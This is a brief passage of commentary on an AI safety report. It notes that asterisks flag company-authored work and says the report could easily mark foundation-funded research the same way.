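The asterisks in the safety report at least let readers spot a company's work at a glance. The report has no similar mark for research funded by a foundation with strong views on AI, although adding one would be easy.
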